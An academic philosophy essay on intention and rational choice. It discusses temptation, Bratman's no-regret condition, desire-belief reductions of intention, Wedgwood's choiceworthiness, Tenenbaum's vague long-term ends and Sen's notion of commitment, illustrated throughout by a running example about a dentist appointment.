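Temptation makes sophisticated choice look worse. Suppose Ana knows at breakfast that by half past two fear will make the pain seem like −6, so the dentist will seem worth only 4 and the lecture still 6. By evening the fear will have passed and the pain will count as −3 again. If Ana is a sophisticated chooser, she foresees that she won't go to the dentist, so she plans to hear the lecture and gets 6. She might also pay, up to a point, to have a friend make her go to the dentist. *Team Reasoning, Framing, and Self-Control* observes that people seem bound to give in to temptation in the framework of decision theory, so self-control is what needs explaining.

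Bratman returned to the problem in 1999, in *Toxin, Temptation, and the Stability of Intention*. As Alberts explains in *Bratman on Intending*, Bratman argued that resolute choice is too restrictive, while sophisticated choice can't explain why an agent should sometimes keep an intention that goes against her current ranking. He proposed a no-regret condition instead. Roughly, an agent should stick to her plan if, at the end, she would be glad to have stuck to it and would regret having given it up. In the evening Ana would regret missing the dentist, but she wouldn't regret leaving the toxin alone.

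| Policy | Toxin | Fear at half past two |
|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated choice | Doesn't intend to drink and gets 0 | Plans to hear the lecture and gets 6 |
| Resolute choice | Intends to drink, drinks and gets 97 | Keeps the appointment and gets 7 |
| No-regret condition | Wouldn't drink, so can't intend to, and gets 0 | Keeps the appointment and gets 7 |

In the case of fear, Ana ranks her options one way at breakfast and in the evening and another way at half past two, and neither ranking determines which should guide her. Under the no-regret condition, the evening ranking should guide her, but that condition is a further principle about how to treat her preferences. A preference theorist could reply that Ana also prefers to act on her calm judgment, but at half past two her fear outweighs that preference too, unless something keeps that preference fixed.

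### Building intention from desire and belief

Even if an agent needs stable plans, those plans might consist of desires and beliefs. According to the simplest reduction, Ana intends to do whatever she most wants to do and believes she can do. This fails because she can know that she most wants to go to the dentist and still not have decided to go.

Michael Ridge adds the missing element in *Humean Intentions* (1998). On his account, roughly, Ana intends to go to the dentist if she wants to go, has no stronger desire that conflicts with going, and wants to stop deliberating about whether to go. Her desire to stop deliberating explains why she regards the matter as settled. It also explains why dramatic news can make her reconsider, since any desire can be outweighed.

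Bratman denies that a combination of desires and beliefs amounts to being settled on something. Someone who lies awake going over a decision may badly want to stop deliberating and still be undecided. Ridge's best reply is to require that the desire be effective, so that the agent actually stops. With that addition, his account fits most ordinary intentions well, but it has more trouble with ties. If the dentist and the lecture are both worth 7 and Ana has stopped deliberating because she wanted to, she satisfies the conditions for intending to go to each of them, yet she may have decided only on the dentist. Ridge could say that deciding makes her desire to see the dentist slightly stronger, but then the decision explains the desire rather than the reverse.

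Neil Sinhababu defends a simpler reduction in *The Desire-Belief Account of Intention Explains Everything* (2013). He argues that an intention is a desire combined with a belief about how to satisfy it, and that the psychology of desire explains the other features of intention. For example, desires direct attention. Because Ana wants a healthy tooth and believes that the dentist can provide it, she notices tram times, thinks about how to get there, and gives less attention to news of the lecture.

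However, attention doesn't always follow decisions. Ana may think longingly about the lecture all the way to the surgery and be no less committed to seeing the dentist. Sinhababu can answer that her desire for a sound tooth still moves her. A stronger objection uses Bratman's contrast between desires, which may rationally conflict, and intentions, which may not. Ana wants both the repair and the lecture and has a belief about how to get each, so if each desire–belief pair were an intention, she would be irrational. The most promising reply is that a desire–belief pair counts as an intention only once it guides what the agent does.

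Cariani thinks the debate matters little to someone designing an artificial agent. Whatever intentions consist of, they play a different role from mere desires in the agent's reasoning, and that is enough reason to represent the two separately.

### What intentions should maximise

Wedgwood accepts that rational intentions maximise some expected value but denies that this value is utility, if utility measures preference. He asks what state of mind a preference is supposed to be and considers three answers.

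If preferences are *likings*, they respond to only some features of a situation and can conflict. Ana likes the idea of going to the dentist because of her tooth and dislikes it because of the pain. This conflict isn't irrational, but it leaves her without a single ranking.

A preference could be a *choice*. On this reading, Ana's preference for the dentist over the lecture is her choice of the dentist, on the condition that she does one or the other. Wedgwood objects that such choices depend on what else is available. If Ana can't compare the dentist with the lecture, both are acceptable when they are the only options. If the dentist with a toothbrush is also available, the dentist without one is no longer acceptable, but the lecture still is. Ana would therefore prefer the lecture to the dentist without a toothbrush in the second situation but not in the first, and a utility function can't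 represent that. The choice reading is also a problem for anyone who wants to derive intentions from preferences. Wedgwood takes choosing to involve forming an intention, so Ana's preferences would already be conditional intentions.

A preference could also be a *judgment* that one thing is better than another. To guide Ana properly, it would have to reflect how much better each option might be and how likely that is. Suppose she thinks hearing the lecture is equally likely to have a goodness of 4 or 8. Its expected goodness is then 6. But if she chooses by this figure, Wedgwood argues, her beliefs about what is good guide her choice, and preference and utility are superfluous. He concludes that rational intentions maximise expected *choiceworthiness*, a kind of goodness. Its ranking of options may be only partial and can change with the options available.

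On the middle reading, decision theorists can reply by representing Ana's uncertain ranking with a set of utility functions and allowing her to choose any option that is best on at least one of them. The plain dentist is never best when a toothbrush is on offer, but the lecture sometimes is, as Wedgwood wants. He describes this method himself. He objects to equating preference with what the agent would choose, but a decision theorist need not equate the two.

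Choiceworthiness is also problematic because, as Wedgwood concedes, it can't be any kind of goodness we understand independently of rational choice. With an ordinary good, a person can reasonably take 100 units for certain over an even chance of 0 or 201, although the gamble has the higher average. So Wedgwood says that choiceworthiness must be tailor-made for a theory of rational choice. A defender of utility can ask why preference can't be tailor-made too. Daniel Hausman, for example, treats a preference as a total comparative evaluation that covers everything the agent considers relevant, and admits that this isn't what people ordinarily mean by the word. Wedgwood sees no difference between such an evaluation and a value judgment.

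Whoever is right, choiceworthiness doesn't explain why Ana should stick with an arbitrary choice. If the dentist and the lecture are equally choiceworthy when she chooses, they will still be equally choiceworthy when she is on the tram, unless choosing the dentist makes it more choiceworthy. That claim would need the same defence against the bootstrapping objection as the view that intentions have normative force of their own.

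### Projects without a decisive moment

Decision theory starts from a preference order over outcomes, but Sergio Tenenbaum's *Rational Powers in Action* (2020) takes the pursuit of ends as basic instead. Many ends, such as writing a book or staying healthy, take a long time to pursue, and it is vague what counts as achieving them. Tenenbaum argues that a preference order misdescribes an agent who has such an end.

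Warren Quinn's self-torturer illustrates the difficulty. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on preferences, a man has a device in his body with settings from 0 to 1,000. Each week he can turn the dial up by one and receive $10,000, or leave it alone, but he can never turn it down. Each step makes a negligible difference to his pain, so each time he prefers to take the money. Eventually he is in such pain that he would give back his whole fortune to return to 0.

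Ana's end of keeping her teeth healthy has the same structure. On any given evening she would rather go straight to bed than brush her teeth, and missing one evening makes no noticeable difference. If she follows this preference every evening, she will lose her teeth. According to Tenenbaum, she needs to brush often enough over the years to count as pursuing her end, but there may be no particular evening when she must. Whether she is rational over the whole period therefore depends on more than whether each evening's choice was rational by itself.

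A decision theorist will answer that the small differences can't all be zero. Suppose that missing a thousand evenings would save Ana 10 points of effort and do 40 points of damage. On average, each missed evening saves 0.01 points of effort and does 0.04 points of damage, so going straight to bed must make her worse off on at least some evenings, whether or not she notices. If she ranks whole patterns of brushing instead of single evenings, she can also choose the best pattern and keep to it. This reply is sound as long as she has such a ranking, but Tenenbaum argues that she may not. "Reasonably healthy teeth" doesn't determine whether 900 evenings of brushing are better than 899, and a theorist who supplies exact figures is giving her a more precise end than the one she has.

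The decision theorist can again use a set of utility functions, one for each way of making the end precise. But many patterns of brushing will then be acceptable, and Ana will have to settle on one and stick to it. Plans raise a similar difficulty even over short periods. Pollock argues in *Decision-Theoretic Planning in Autonomous Agents* that an agent can't evaluate plans directly by their expected values, because they differ in scope and interact with plans she has already adopted. A plan to see the dentist and then a friend covers more of Ana's day than a plan to hear the lecture, so she can't simply compare their totals.

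### Acting on aims that are not one's own

The economist Amartya Sen uses "commitment" in a different sense, which he distinguished from sympathy in *Rational Fools* (1977). You act from sympathy if another person's suffering makes you feel worse and you help, and from commitment if it doesn't make you feel worse but you think it wrong and are ready to help stop it. He later argued that people can act on commitments that don't reflect their own goals.

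In one of Sen's examples, a plane passenger in a window seat is enjoying the sun when his neighbour asks him to lower the shade so that he can play a computer game. The passenger thinks the game is a waste of time and would rather have the sun, but he lowers the shade. According to Sen, he is letting his neighbour pursue his own aims, without adopting those aims or trying to promote his neighbour's welfare.

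The strongest reply uses Hausman's broad notion of preference. If the passenger has taken into account everything he considers relevant, including what he owes to a stranger, then he prefers overall to lower the shade. He likes the sun more, but liking is only one of the things he weighs. On this view, Sen has shown that preferences needn't be selfish, or even concerned with the agent's own projects, but he hasn't shown that people act against their preferences.

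In *Rational Fools*, Sen complained that economists expect a single ranking to represent a person's interests, her idea of what should be done and her actual choices. The broad notion of preference avoids contradiction by letting the ranking reflect whatever moves her. Suppose Ana has promised the dentist that she will come, and keeps the appointment even when the value of the lecture rises to 7.5. We can add a point to the value of the appointment for the promise, which brings it to 8, and say that she still prefers it. This is informative if we have independent evidence of how much the promise matters to her, such as what she would give up to keep it on other occasions. If our only evidence is that she stayed on the tram, we have inferred the extra point from her commitment and can't use it to explain that commitment.
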